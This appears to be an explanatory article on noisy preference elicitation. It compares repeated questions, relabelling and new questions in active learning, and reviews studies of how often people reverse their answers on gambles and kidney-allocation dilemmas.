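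These worst-case guarantees overstate how many answers a good method needs. *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021) describes binary search strategies that match the theoretical minimum up to lower-order terms. For 1,024 weights and a 10% error rate, the main term of that minimum is 10/0.53, or about 19 answers.

### Repeating a comparison with different patients

In Nowak's framework, a repeated question can use different options. He groups questions into cells so that, under any given hypothesis, all the questions in a cell have the same answer. His voting procedure only requires the R questions to come from one cell. In the kidney example, the system could first ask about two patients who would each gain 25 years of life, then about two who would each gain 10. If A has one more dependent and B has waited four years longer in both questions, the two questions have the same answer under any linear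 utility function.

Changing the patients makes it harder for the respondent to recognise the question and copy their earlier answer. It can also help with persistent errors that come from something specific to one description. But a respondent who misunderstands "elderly dependent" will make the same mistake with any pair of patients.

The substitution also relies on the hypothesis class being right. If the respondent gives dependents more weight when both patients have little time to gain, the two comparisons are different questions, and someone who answers them differently may not have made an error. An exact repeat avoids this problem because the patients are the same both times.

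### When errors are persistent

Under persistent noise, the system has to find mistakes by comparing answers to different questions. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, begin with a simple case in which exactly one answer is wrong, but the system doesn't know which. If every two hypotheses differ on at least three questions, asking all the questions identifies the correct hypothesis, because it disagrees with only one answer and every other hypothesis disagrees with at least two.

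The kidney example fails this condition. The values 1.5 and 3.5 differ only at k = 2 and k = 3, so a respondent with either value could answer A at k = 2 and B at k = 3 with one mistake. If every question has a 10% chance of a persistent error, the system also can't reliably separate 1.5 from 2.5, because only k = 2 distinguishes them and no other question can correct a wrong answer there.

Golovin and colleagues turn the single-error problem into an error-free one by making a "noisy" copy of each hypothesis for every question that might be answered wrongly. With eight weights and seven questions, there are 56 copies. Each copy predicts every answer with certainty, including the wrong one. The system only needs to identify which weight the true copy belongs to.

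Halving can waste many questions here because it also selects questions to separate copies of the same weight. Golovin and colleagues give an example with n equally likely hypotheses, where test i is positive only if hypothesis i is true, and the system only needs to know whether hypothesis n is true. Test n is enough, but every test rules out the same amount of probability on average, so halving may run the others first and use about n/2 tests.

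Their algorithm, EC², links only copies that belong to different weights and chooses the question expected to cut the greatest total weight of links. They published a proof that the number of questions it asks is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. In *Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes*, Jia, Navidi and colleagues (2023) report that this proof relied on a flawed claim in Golovin and Krause's earlier work. Nan and Saligrama found the error in 2017, and in 2021 Esfandiari and colleagues proved a corrected bound that also depends on the number of tests.

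Jia and colleagues develop algorithms for problems with many more uncertain answers. In their model, a test's result is fixed under some hypotheses and a coin toss under others, and the system knows in advance which are which. They require the system to identify the correct hypothesis with certainty, so they assume that for every pair of hypotheses, at least one test has fixed and different results. In their experiments, the adaptive algorithm's cost was typically within 20% of a theoretical minimum. They also show that persistent noise is the more general model, because a system can represent independent noise by listing many copies of each test and treating each repeat as a new test.

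Often no set of questions can remove all doubt. Chen and colleagues therefore aim for a small chance of error, and their algorithm, ECED, reduces the weight of a link when an answer makes one of its hypotheses less plausible. Their bound on the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the highest error rate on any question, so raising ε from 10% to 40% multiplies the bound by at least 16. The number of repeats needed for voting grows in the same way, but with persistent noise, a system has to find enough different questions to ask.

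Sorting shows what a system loses when it can't repeat a comparison. *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* (2025) lists independent noise without resampling as one of the standard models of error. In this model, errors on different pairs are independent, but each pair has only one answer. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling*, give the example of a football league in which each match result is an imperfect sign of which team is better.

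If repeats are allowed, a system can recover the full order of n items by running an ordinary sorting algorithm and repeating each comparison about log n times. This takes on the order of n log² n comparisons, and more sophisticated methods need only n log n. Without repeats, Braverman and Mossel note that the system can't expect to recover the true order, because it has just one unreliable answer about each pair of neighbours. But they prove that the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers is very likely to place every item within about log n positions of its true place, and that a system can find such a ranking with on the order of n log n comparisons, similar to the number needed with repeats.

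### Near-ties and endless repeats

The imaginary respondent values two dependents exactly as much as three years of waiting. If patient E has two more dependents and patient F has waited three years longer, the respondent chooses at random every time. Maximum entropy sampling, also called uncertainty sampling, gives this question the highest possible score, one bit, and a hundred answers split evenly between E and F would not lower it. If nothing prevents repeats, the rule can keep choosing the same pair forever. Deleting answered questions prevents this, but the rule then picks the next closest tie.

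Information gain avoids this because it subtracts the uncertainty due to noise. Suppose the weight on waiting is known to be 0.20, and t is either 1.5 or 2.5 with equal probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that the respondent chooses E is 50% in the first case and 60% in the second. The answer is almost completely unpredictable, with an entropy of 0.99 bits, but it provides only 0.007 bits of information about t.

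Another question compares two patients who differ only in that one has three more dependents. The chance of choosing that patient is 71% if t is 1.5 and 82% if t is 2.5. Uncertainty sampling gives this question a lower score (0.79 bits), even though the answer provides more information about t (0.011 bits). An error-free respondent's answer would reveal nothing about t, because both values predict the same choice. With Bradley-Terry errors, the less weight a respondent gives to dependents, the more often they choose the patient with fewer. Repeating the question can therefore measure the strength of a preference as well as its direction, but only if the respondent's errors follow the assumed formula.

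Other scoring rules can also give uninformative tests high scores. Chen and colleagues tested a version of EC² that multiplies the weight of each link by the probability of the observed answer under each of the two hypotheses it connects. In a small example with three hypotheses, a coin toss scored 0.18, while a useful, error-free test scored 0.112. The coin toss scored higher because it lowered the weight of every link, even though it didn't favor any hypothesis. ECED subtracts a correction so that any test that favors no hypothesis scores zero.

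Golovin and colleagues compared several rules for choosing questions about lotteries. The goal was to identify which of four economic theories had produced a set of simulated answers, which contained Bradley-Terry errors. Uncertainty sampling, halving and the expected value of information all did significantly worse than random questions. Information gain did better than random questions, and a faster approximation of EC² did better still when the theories had fixed parameters. When the parameters were also uncertain, information gain did marginally better than the approximation. The researchers then used the approximation to choose 30 lottery questions for each of 11 people. The algorithm excluded questions it had already asked, so the results can't show whether their errors were independent or persistent.

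## Should a fixed budget go to second answers or to new questions?

A project that can afford 3,000 answers can ask 3,000 questions once or 1,000 questions three times. Most research on this choice comes from machine learning, where companies pay people (annotators) to label items such as photographs or web pages and then train a model on the labels. Relabelling, which means buying another label for an item that already has one, makes that item's label more reliable, but the same money could have bought a label for a new item.

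### A budget of 60 answers

Suppose a program has to learn which of 100 types of patient record mention an elderly dependent. All the types are equally common, and each has one correct answer. Every label costs the same and has an independent 80% chance of being right. The program stores the majority label for each type and guesses at random for unlabeled types.

With 60 answers, the project could label 60 types once. The program would then be right on 80% of those and half of the other 40, or 68% overall. If the project instead labels 20 types three times each, the majority label is right 89.6% of the time, but the program has to guess on the other 80 types, so its overall accuracy is 58%. In this example, each extra label in a vote of three adds p(1 − p) times as much accuracy as a label for a new type, where p is the accuracy of a single label, so it adds at most a quarter as much.

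Second answers become a better use of the budget once the project runs out of new types. With 300 answers, labelling every type once uses 100 of them and gives 80% accuracy. Spending the other 200 on second and third labels raises accuracy to 89.6%, but only because the errors are independent.

Real models generalise, so a correct label improves predictions about similar items and a wrong one can make them worse. This affects the value of both new questions and second answers.

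### Training a model on noisy labels

In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) tested the trade-off on 12 existing datasets. They hid the correct labels and simulated annotators who gave the correct label with a fixed probability. They then trained decision trees, which classify items through a series of simple tests, and measured the trees' accuracy on correctly labelled items they had set aside.

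On a dataset of mushrooms, with annotators who were right 60% of the time, relabelling an initial set of 100 examples improved the model more than labelling new ones, even though the unlabelled examples were free. With 80% accuracy and an initial set of 50, labelling new examples worked better, because a model can learn only a limited amount from 50 examples, even if every label is correct.

Relabelling looks better when items are expensive. If obtaining an item costs three times as much as labelling it, an item with one label costs four units and an item with five labels costs eight, so collecting five labels per item only halves the number of items. If each label is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of five is right 68% of the time. In this setting, Sheng and colleagues found that voting beat single labels on 11 of 12 datasets and tied on the other. Preference elicitation rarely works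 this way, because a system can generate new pairs of patients at almost no cost and most of the budget goes to the respondent's time.

Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) got a more mixed result in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*. With annotators who were right only 55% of the time, relabelling helped on five of 12 datasets. They traced the differences to the model's expressiveness, the annotators' accuracy and the size of the budget.

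Expressiveness is the range of patterns a model can fit. Suppose a model has to predict from age whether someone counts as a senior citizen, and the true cut-off is 65. A model that can choose only one cut-off will put it close to 65 despite scattered errors, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones on both sides, but a model that can divide ages into any number of ranges may create a separate range for each wrong label. In simulations with 50 features, 500 labels and 75% accuracy, two linear methods did best with single labels, while decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour models did better with relabelling. A linear utility function with four features can fit very few patterns, so this result favors new questions in the kidney example.

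Relabelling doesn't help when annotators are always right, and it helps little when they are close to guessing. A majority vote of three labels raises accuracy from 75% to 84%, but only from 55% to 57%. In the simulations, votes of up to five or seven labels helped decision trees most when annotators were right about 65% of the time.

Lin and colleagues found that larger budgets favored labelling new items once, even though they leave money for relabelling too. Relabelling produced better decision trees at first, but single labels overtook it at a budget of about 60,000 labels when labels were 75% accurate, and at about 4,000 when they were 55% accurate. Unlike the example with 100 types, their simulation could always generate new items. With enough items, the model can learn despite the errors.

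In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) found a different pattern with poker hands. They trained a neural network to predict which of two hands was more likely to win, given the first three shared cards. Each label came from dealing the last two cards at random and recording the winner, so a second deal gave an independent second answer. Networks trained on fewer deals per hand learned faster at first but generally reached a lower peak, although too many deals also made training very inefficient. In a separate experiment with handwritten digits, relabelling became more valuable as the noise increased. A larger budget therefore doesn't favor single labels for every model and training method.

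### Choosing what to relabel

A system can relabel some items more than others. Sheng and colleagues also compared several rules for choosing which items to relabel. Each item started with three labels from annotators who were right 60% of the time, and the system couldn't add new items. The table shows the average accuracy of the resulting models across the 12 datasets.

| Which items get more labels | Average accuracy |
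|---|---|
| All items in turn | 73.7% |
| Items whose existing labels leave the most doubt | 76.4% |
| Items the model is least sure about | 78.8% |
| Items that score high on both kinds of doubt | 79.5% |

The mix of labels on an item can be a misleading measure of how uncertain its true class is. Suppose each label has a 60% chance of being correct and both classes are equally likely at the start. An item with 600 positive and 400 negative labels is then almost certainly positive, while an item with three labels, all positive, has only a 77% chance of being positive. A rule that chooses items by how mixed their labels are therefore collects too many labels on a few items and never returns to others whose labels agree but are wrong.

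Standard active learning rules can also get stuck on one item when they can choose between old and new items. *Re-Active Learning* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2016) shows how this happens with uncertainty sampling. The item closest to the model's boundary may already have a label. If a second label agrees with the first, the majority label and the model don't change, so the item is still the closest and the system chooses it again. This can happen even if every answer is correct, unlike with near-ties, where uncertainty sampling gets stuck because the answers are unpredictable.

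Expected error reduction, which requests the label predicted to reduce the model's errors most, can fail in a similar way. The system may predict that labelling any new item would make the model temporarily worse, while relabelling a heavily labelled item would change nothing. It then keeps requesting the useless label, because no change is better than a predicted loss.

Lin and colleagues propose impact sampling, which looks for the label that could change the most predictions. If L is the set of labels so far and h_L is the model trained on them, the impact of receiving answer y for item x is

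ψ_y(x) = P(h_L(x′) ≠ h_(L + (x, y))(x′))

where x′ is a randomly chosen item. The system retrains the model with each possible answer and counts how many predictions change. An item with many matching labels has no impact, because one more answer can't change its majority label.

On its own, this rule would also pass over an item with two wrong labels, since a single correct label can't outvote them. Lin and colleagues therefore calculate the effect of reversing the majority and divide it by the number of labels needed to do so. This item would need three correct labels, so its score is a third of the calculated effect. They report that their methods significantly outperformed standard active learning on both artificial and real data.

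Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, use a score that is cheaper to calculate:

s = (w_M p_M + w̄/K + Σ w_j p_j) / (w_M + w̄ + Σ w_j)

Here p_M is the probability that the model gives to the item's current best label, and p_j is the probability implied by annotator j's answer. The weights w_M and w_j reflect how reliable the model and each annotator seem to be, w̄ is the average annotator's weight, and K is the number of possible labels. For a new item, which has no labels yet, the sums over annotators are zero. The system buys labels for the items with the lowest scores. If the model is equally confident about two items and one already has a label that matches the model's prediction, the system chooses the new item. If the model is confident in a different label from the one an item already has, the system may buy another label for that item.

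In one test, Goh and Mueller started with 500 labelled items and 1,500 unlabelled ones from a robot navigation dataset. They bought labels in batches of 100 and sent each batch to a new simulated annotator. At every error rate they tried, ActiveLab did at least as well as a method that only labelled new items, and its advantage was larger when there were more errors. They conclude that relabelling appears vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong.

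Goh and Mueller say this contradicts the 2014 results from Lin and colleagues. But the earlier experiments applied one relabelling policy to randomly chosen items, while ActiveLab relabels only items that look doubtful. Relabelling everything can waste money even if a few second labels are worth buying. The single-label method in Goh and Mueller's test also chose its items by a different rule, so relabelling may not explain all of the difference.

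### Comparing two finished models

Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that when a test set is meant to find the better of two models, a fixed budget is usually better spent on labelling new examples than on relabelling old ones. Lin and colleagues (2014) had treated test sets as a clear case for relabelling, because a test needs accurate labels.

Their theorem is about choosing the better of two finished models that sort items into two classes. The tester has a fixed number of labels, each independent and more likely to be right than wrong, and picks the model that agrees with more of them. If the budget is large enough, getting one label per item gives the tester the best chance of picking the better model.

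A simplified calculation shows why. If the better model is more accurate by ε and each label is right with probability q, its expected lead per item is (2q − 1)ε. Taking a vote of three multiplies this lead by

1 + 2q(1 − q)

which is at most 1.5. Using three times as many items instead makes the lead stand out more clearly from random variation by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. With 80% accuracy, voting multiplies the lead by only 1.32. The actual proof needs more precise bounds, and Dorner and Hardt also calculated exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of smaller budgets and accuracies. One label per item was consistently best.

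The result can fail if the errors systematically favor the worse model, if voting improves the labels mainly in ways that help the better model, or if new items are expensive. It also doesn't apply to training a model or measuring its accuracy. If each item has a single label and those labels are right 80% of the time, even a perfect model would match only about 80% of them.

In preference elicitation, the same reasoning suggests using new pairs to decide which of two fitted utility functions better predicts a respondent's choices, as long as the errors are independent and don't favor either function.

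### Should a doubtful item go back to the same person?

Recent work disagrees about what to do with a label that looks wrong. Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025), in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, recommend labelling a similar item rather than relabelling the same one. They assume that the pool contains enough similar items and that an annotator who mislabelled an item would probably do so again.

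Shafir and colleagues' method, Noise-Aware Active Sampling, works with selection rules that try to cover every region of the data. These rules normally treat a region as covered once an item in it has been labelled. The method first runs a filter that looks for wrong labels. If an item fails, the system leaves its region open and chooses a different item there. This improved several selection rules on image datasets with simulated errors. On a set of photographs with human labels, 40.2% of them wrong, a version that sampled less from error-prone regions generally did better than the original rule. These comparisons show that replacing suspicious items helps, but they don't test replacement against relabelling.

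In *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, Forhad and Shi (2026) send suspicious items back to the same annotator, meaning those that lie close to the model's decision boundary or whose labels conflict with those of similar items. With 30% of labels wrong, this method reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 88% for relabeling random items. On a harder set of color photographs, the figures were 47% and 43%.

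They also tested errors that followed a pattern, such as labelling a 7 as a 1. After 50 rounds, their method reached 84.9% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for a method that spent the whole budget on new items. But relabelling can help in such a test only if the simulated annotator sometimes corrects a mistake.

Forhad and Shi justify this by treating errors as rare and independent. They use a Poisson formula to estimate how quickly repeated labelling removes errors. At a 30% error rate, the formula gives a 0.3% chance of three wrong labels. The correct figure for three independent labels is 0.3³, or 2.7%, and the chance that a majority are wrong is 21.6%.

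They also argue that asking one annotator repeatedly is equivalent to asking a group with the same average error rate. That is true of a single label, but the average doesn't show whether an annotator would repeat the same mistakes. Suppose each person in a group mislabels a different 10% of items. When one person gets an item wrong, a second person will usually label it correctly, but the first person would get it wrong again.

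Shafir and colleagues accept that relabelling could help if several annotators are available or there is good reason to expect an annotator to change their mind. So the disagreement is largely about how people behave when they see an item again, and neither set of simulations can settle that.

### Asking someone else

A second person is often the better choice for questions of fact, because they can correct the first person's slips and any misunderstanding they don't share. The two people's errors may still be correlated, because some items mislead nearly everyone. Sheng and colleagues expected this correlation among real annotators.

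A preference belongs to one person, so a different answer from someone else need not be an error by either of them. Suppose 70% of people would give a kidney to patient A, and the system wants to know which patient one particular respondent prefers. Before asking, it can only assume a 30% chance that the respondent prefers B. If the respondent says B, and people misreport their preference 10% of the time, this rises to

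0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 79%

If the respondent is asked again and independently gives the same answer, the probability rises to 97%. An answer from another randomly chosen person leaves it at 79%, because the system already knows how common each preference is. A majority vote among a large group would choose A, even if everyone answered carefully. Other people's answers can give the system a reasonable starting point but not show whether this respondent made a mistake.

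If the goal is to learn what most people prefer, the system needs other people's answers. Dorner and Hardt define the correct label as the one that most of the annotator population would choose. Under that definition, asking the same person twice improves the estimate of that person's view, while asking a new person adds another view.

For a single respondent, new questions are usually the better use of a small budget, since there are many pairs to ask about and a linear model can average out many errors. A few repeats can still be worthwhile because they help measure how reliable the answers are. ActiveLab estimates each annotator's reliability from items that several people have labelled, but with one respondent, the system has to ask the same person again. Without repeats, the system may not be able to distinguish a careless respondent from a consistent one whose preferences its model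 can't represent.

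## How often do people change their answer when the same question returns?

People almost never change their answer when one option is clearly better, but they often do when the two are close. Across whole sets of questions, most reported rates fall between about 10% and 25%. The rates vary partly because the questions differ and partly because researchers count changes differently.

### Choices between gambles

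Since at least 1951, economists and psychologists have asked people the same question more than once, usually as a choice between two gambles. *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024) cites eight earlier studies in which people contradicted themselves, including one by John Hey and Chris Orme from 1994. Its first experiment used 50 pairs of gambles with prizes between −£1 and £5. Participants saw every pair four times in one session and got no feedback. They knew that the computer would pick one of their choices at the end and play it for real money.

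In three of the pairs, one gamble was plainly better. Spicer and colleagues removed 11 of the 166 participants because their answers to these pairs suggested they might have been choosing at random, then analysed the other 47 pairs. Two answers from the same person to the same pair differed 19.3% of the time. In a second experiment, 28 people answered 72 pairs twelve times over three days, and two answers differed 24.0% of the time. The figures the researchers give for earlier experiments work out at 10.2% for a 2001 experiment by Hey, who compared only neighbouring rounds, and 21% for one by Andreas Glöckner and Thorsten Pachur in 2012.

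Repeating the questions in the same order made no difference. Answers became more consistent with practice, and two answers to the same question agreed less often when more rounds separated them. If people only made independent errors at a constant rate, neither pattern would appear. Practice did not improve the choices by the usual standard of average payoff. In the first experiment, 88% of participants gradually shifted away from the gamble with the higher average payoff.

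How close the options are in value matters far more than any of this. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) gave 103 students in Zurich 37 pairs of lotteries, four times each and never twice in a row. In 18.8% of cases, a student's four answers to a pair were not all the same. Some of the pairs came from a 2017 experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, who had sorted them into easy and hard ones. The figure was 1.5% for the easy pairs and 50.5% for the hard ones. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the hard pairs were those in which the two lotteries had nearly the same utility.

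Forgetting the earlier answer can't explain all of these changes. In one part of the 2017 experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva warned people that each question would appear three times in a row. Even so, 71% of them changed their answer at least once, always on a hard pair.

### Three percentages from the same answers

The similar rates of 18.8% from Zurich and 19.3% from the first British experiment measure different things. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues counted how often a set of four answers contained any disagreement, while Spicer and colleagues compared the answers two at a time.

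The Zurich researchers also published the full breakdown, so it's possible to calculate the other measures. Of 3,811 sets of four answers, 512 split three to one and 204 split two to two. Four answers make six possible pairs. Three of those pairs disagree in a three-to-one split and four disagree in a two-to-two split, so the chance that two answers differ is

(512 × 3/6 + 204 × 4/6) / 3,811 = 10.3%

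A third measure is the share of answers that depart from the person's own most frequent answer. A three-to-one split contains one such answer and a two-to-two split contains two, which gives

(512 × 1 + 204 × 2) / (3,811 × 4) = 6.0%

The same students therefore changed their answers 18.8%, 10.3% or 6.0% of the time, depending on how a change is defined. By Spicer and colleagues' measure, they were about twice as consistent as the British participants.

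None of these percentages is an error rate. Suppose that the respondent has a fixed preference and that each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Two answers differ when the first is wrong and the second right, or the other way round, so the chance of disagreement is

d = 2p(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

A disagreement rate of 15% therefore implies that about 8% of answers are wrong. The error rate is only a little over half the disagreement rate because either answer could be the mistaken one. The disagreement rates of 19.3% and 24.0% in the British experiments correspond to error rates of about 11% and 14%. The 10% error rate in the earlier kidney calculations would produce 18% disagreement, so it was a realistic choice for questions like these.

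The conversion assumes that every question carries the same risk of error. Suppose 30% of the questions are exact ties, which the respondent settles by a mental coin toss, and the rest are so easy that nobody gets them wrong. Two answers to the same question will then differ 15% of the time. But the coin tosses go against any given "right" answer half the time, so the average error rate is 15%, not the 8% the formula gives. When errors cluster on hard questions, the formula underestimates the error rate. It also misses errors that people repeat and counts real changes of mind as errors.

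Counting departures from a person's most frequent answer has a different flaw: the result depends on how many times the researcher asks. Someone who answers by tossing a coin will, on average, depart from their most frequent answer 25% of the time if they answer twice, 34% if they answer six times, 38% for ten answers and 41% for twenty. Both kidney studies below use this measure, so their figures have a ceiling well below 50%.

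### Star ratings

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, often learn from ratings instead of comparisons. Developers tend to treat a rating as a fact about the user's taste. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver examined how much noise these ratings contain in *I Like It... I Like It Not* (2009). Their companion paper with Nava Tintarev, *Rate it again* (2009), describes users as inconsistent enough to affect the accuracy of predictions. It proposes having users rate items again and using the second ratings to clean up the data before the system learns from it. Researchers call such inconsistency natural noise to distinguish it from malicious noise, which is false feedback that attackers plant to bias the recommendations (*Critique on Natural Noise in Recommender Systems*).

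A changed rating is weaker evidence of instability than a reversed choice. Someone who gives two films five and three stars one week, then four and three the next, has changed a rating but still prefers the same film. Researchers therefore measure how much ratings change as well as how often. If each rating contains an independent error with a standard deviation of half a star, the difference between two ratings of the same film has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.7 stars. Even perfect predictions of the user's taste would then miss new ratings by about half a star, a limit researchers call the magic barrier.

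### Ten sessions of kidney decisions

People might hold their moral views more firmly than their tastes in films or small bets. Boerstler and colleagues tested this with the kidney comparisons described earlier. They recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two through Prolific, an online service that supplies research participants. They invited everyone to ten sessions over two weeks, five days a week.

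Most of the 60 comparisons in each session were random pairs of patients, but six pairs appeared in every session, once each in Study One and twice each in Study Two. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of the features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. Two further comparisons checked whether participants were paying attention by including a patient who would lose years of life from the transplant. The researchers discarded every session in which a participant failed either check.

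Three of the returning pairs were designed to be uncontroversial. In one, from Study Two, both patients would gain ten years of life and neither had elderly dependents. Patient B had waited seven years and patient A had waited one. B would also work longer hours and was of normal weight, while A was morbidly obese. Participants chose B 99.5% of the time.

The other three pairs were meant to divide opinion. In one, patient A had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, compared with three for patient B. But B would gain 20 years of life, compared with ten for A, and would work twice as many hours. A was underweight and B was obese. Participants chose A in 53% of cases.

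Boerstler and colleagues defined stability as the share of a person's answers to a given pair that matched their more frequent choice. Someone who chose the same patient eight times out of ten was 80% stable on that pair. In Study Two, average stability was 99.0% to 99.6% on the uncontroversial pairs and 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% on the controversial ones. Response instability, the share of answers that went the other way, was therefore 1% or less on the uncontroversial pairs and 12% to 14% on the controversial ones.

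Participants varied widely around these averages. On each controversial pair, between 15 and 23 participants gave the same answer every time, while eight or nine made their usual choice less than 70% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants in the analysis gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, we can estimate that two answers from the same person to a controversial pair would differ about one time in five, which is close to the rate for the British gambles.

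Few of these changes were accidental clicks. When asked to confirm each choice in Study Two, people went back in fewer than 2% of cases.

Study One found higher stability, but two of its three "controversial" pairs were not controversial, since participants agreed on them about 92% of the time. On the third, which did divide opinion, average stability was 89.7%. The paper's abstract gives a range of around 10–18% for instability on controversial pairs, but the averages in its tables run from 10.3% to 14.2%.

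Results are similar for other moral questions. In a 2023 study by Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, cited by Boerstler and colleagues, 8% to 20% of participants reversed their judgement on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

### Comparing models from different sessions

Because six pairs are a small sample of anyone's moral views, Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the predictions of each person's models on every possible pair of patients. They used logistic regression, which is linear, and random forests, which combine many decision trees. The table shows how often random forests from two of a person's sessions made the same prediction.

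| Models compared | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of a simulated respondent who never errs | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Two sessions of the same participant | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Two different participants, using all their sessions | 75.2% | 73.4% |

The simulated respondent applied fixed rules in a fixed order. For example, it favored whoever had waited longer and considered dependents only if the waiting times were equal. Models fitted to its answers still disagreed on more than 11% of pairs, because 60 answers are too few to determine the rules exactly. Only the seven to nine percentage point gap between the first two rows is related to people being inconsistent.

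Boerstler and colleagues take this gap as evidence that participants changed how they made decisions from one session to the next. The evidence is weak because the simulated respondent made no errors. A person with fixed weights and random errors would also produce different answers in each session, and therefore different models.

The researchers were also surprised that people agreed with themselves only about six points more than with one another. The true difference is probably larger, because the models of different participants each learned from all of a person's sessions, while those in the middle row each learned from only one, and more data makes a model more reliable.

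### A larger study with five sessions

The two studies had 19 and 52 participants, too few to say much about differences between people. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), who include several of the same researchers, repeated the design on a larger scale in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They planned five sessions of 60 comparisons, on average about 45 hours apart, and described each patient by eight features, including past violent crimes and the chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney.

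Six pairs again appeared twice in every session. This time the researchers varied the difficulty by changing the number of trade-offs:

- In two pairs, one feature favored one patient and the other seven favored the other.
- In two pairs, each patient had the advantage on two features and the remaining four were equal or nearly so.
- In two pairs, each patient had the advantage on four features.

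Average response instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the six pairs. It was lowest on the two pairs with a single feature on one side and significantly higher on the other four. It also rose when a participant's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, so the same pair could be harder for some participants than for others. Participants answered each pair six to ten times, so someone choosing at random would have shown an instability of about 34% to 38%, which is less than twice the highest average.

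Keswani and colleagues then fitted a logistic model to each session and compared its predictions with those from the person's other sessions, on 10,000 random pairs of patients. Two models will agree on many pairs by luck alone, so the researchers corrected for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, their stability is 0.6. Identical predictions score 1, and agreement no better than chance scores 0.

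Models from sessions further apart in time agreed less, though the correlation was only −0.12. This is a weak sign of drift, a lasting change in preferences, because independent errors would be just as likely to make answers differ after a day as after a week.

### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on both measures, answer stability and model stability, to see whether different people changed in different ways.

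| Answers | Models | Participants | How their models changed over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began fairly simple and relied more and more on one feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Also became simpler, from a more complex start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing their importance |

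The table divides participants at the median, so about half had to count as unstable on each measure, however steady the whole group was. It therefore can't show what share of people have unstable preferences in any absolute sense. The two measures also overlap, because the six repeated pairs supplied 12 of the 60 answers used to build each model. This helps explain why people with unstable answers usually had unstable models too.

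The groups still differed in how well a model could predict their answers. Keswani and colleagues trained neural networks on 80% of each person's answers and tested them on the rest. With a network based on the Bradley-Terry model, the error rate for people who were unstable on both measures was 16 percentage points higher than for those who were stable on both, and 11 points higher than for either mixed group. The researchers also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's answers, pooled. That narrowed the gap between the most and least stable groups to five points, but only because the pooled model was worse for everybody, especially for the people who were easiest to predict.

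Some of the 16-point gap would remain even if the system had learned everyone's preferences perfectly, because the test answers contain the same inconsistencies as the training answers. So although the gap shows that unstable people are harder to predict, it doesn't measure how far the fitted weights were from their real ones.

### Do predictions get worse with time?

If errors are random and preferences stay fixed, a model trained on Monday should do equally well on Wednesday and the following Monday. Keswani and colleagues tested this by training a model on a single session and tracking its error rate in later sessions, ten questions at a time. For the group that was unstable on both measures, the error rate rose significantly when the model was trained on the first, third or fourth session, but the rise was not statistically significant when it was trained on the second.

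The increase in error was modest compared with the gap between groups. The researchers fitted the error rate as a function of the logarithm of the number of questions since training. If they used the natural logarithm, their estimates for models trained on the first session imply that the error grew from about 27% after ten questions to about 31% after 240 for the least stable group, and from about 15% to 17% for the most stable group. In the same regression, the error for people with unstable answers but stable models rose at least as fast as for the least stable group, so predictions also got worse for people whose models had settled.

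Participants answered more questions as the days passed, so the design can't show whether someone changed an answer because a week had gone by or because they had considered another 200 pairs of patients.

### The results side by side

The percentages in the last column are comparable only where the measure is the same.

| Study | What people chose between | Times asked | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
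| Spicer and colleagues, first experiment | Gambles | 4, in one session | Two answers differ | 19.3% |
| Spicer and colleagues, second experiment | Gambles | 12, over three days | Two answers differ | 24.0% |
| Hey (2001) | Gambles | 5 | Answers in neighbouring rounds differ | 10.2% |
| Glöckner and Pachur (2012) | Gambles | 2 | Two answers differ | 21% |
| Alós-Ferrer and colleagues | Lotteries | 4, in one session | Not all four answers the same | 18.8% (easy pairs 1.5%, hard pairs 50.5%) |
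| Boerstler and colleagues, Study One | Kidney patients | Up to 10, over two weeks | Departure from most frequent answer | About 1% on uncontroversial pairs, 10.3% on the one controversial pair |
| Boerstler and colleagues, Study Two | Kidney patients | Up to 20, over two weeks | Departure from most frequent answer | 1% or less on uncontroversial pairs, 12–14% on controversial ones |
| Keswani and colleagues | Kidney patients | 6 to 10, over three to five sessions | Departure from most frequent answer | 6–20%, depending on the pair |

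Many people dropped out of the kidney studies. Boerstler and colleagues analysed only participants who had given at least half of the 600 answers, which left 19 of 30 in Study One and 52 of 82 in Study Two. Of the 1,410 participants in the larger study, only 404 gave valid answers in three or more sessions, and 132 in all five. People who keep coming back and pass every attention check are probably more careful than those who leave, so these studies may understate how often an ordinary respondent changes their answer.

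The participants were also members of the public deciding about imaginary kidney patients, so their answers had no real consequences. Both teams acknowledge that medical professionals might answer differently. The lack of stakes probably doesn't fully explain the changed answers, though, because people also contradicted themselves about gambles that could pay small amounts of real money.

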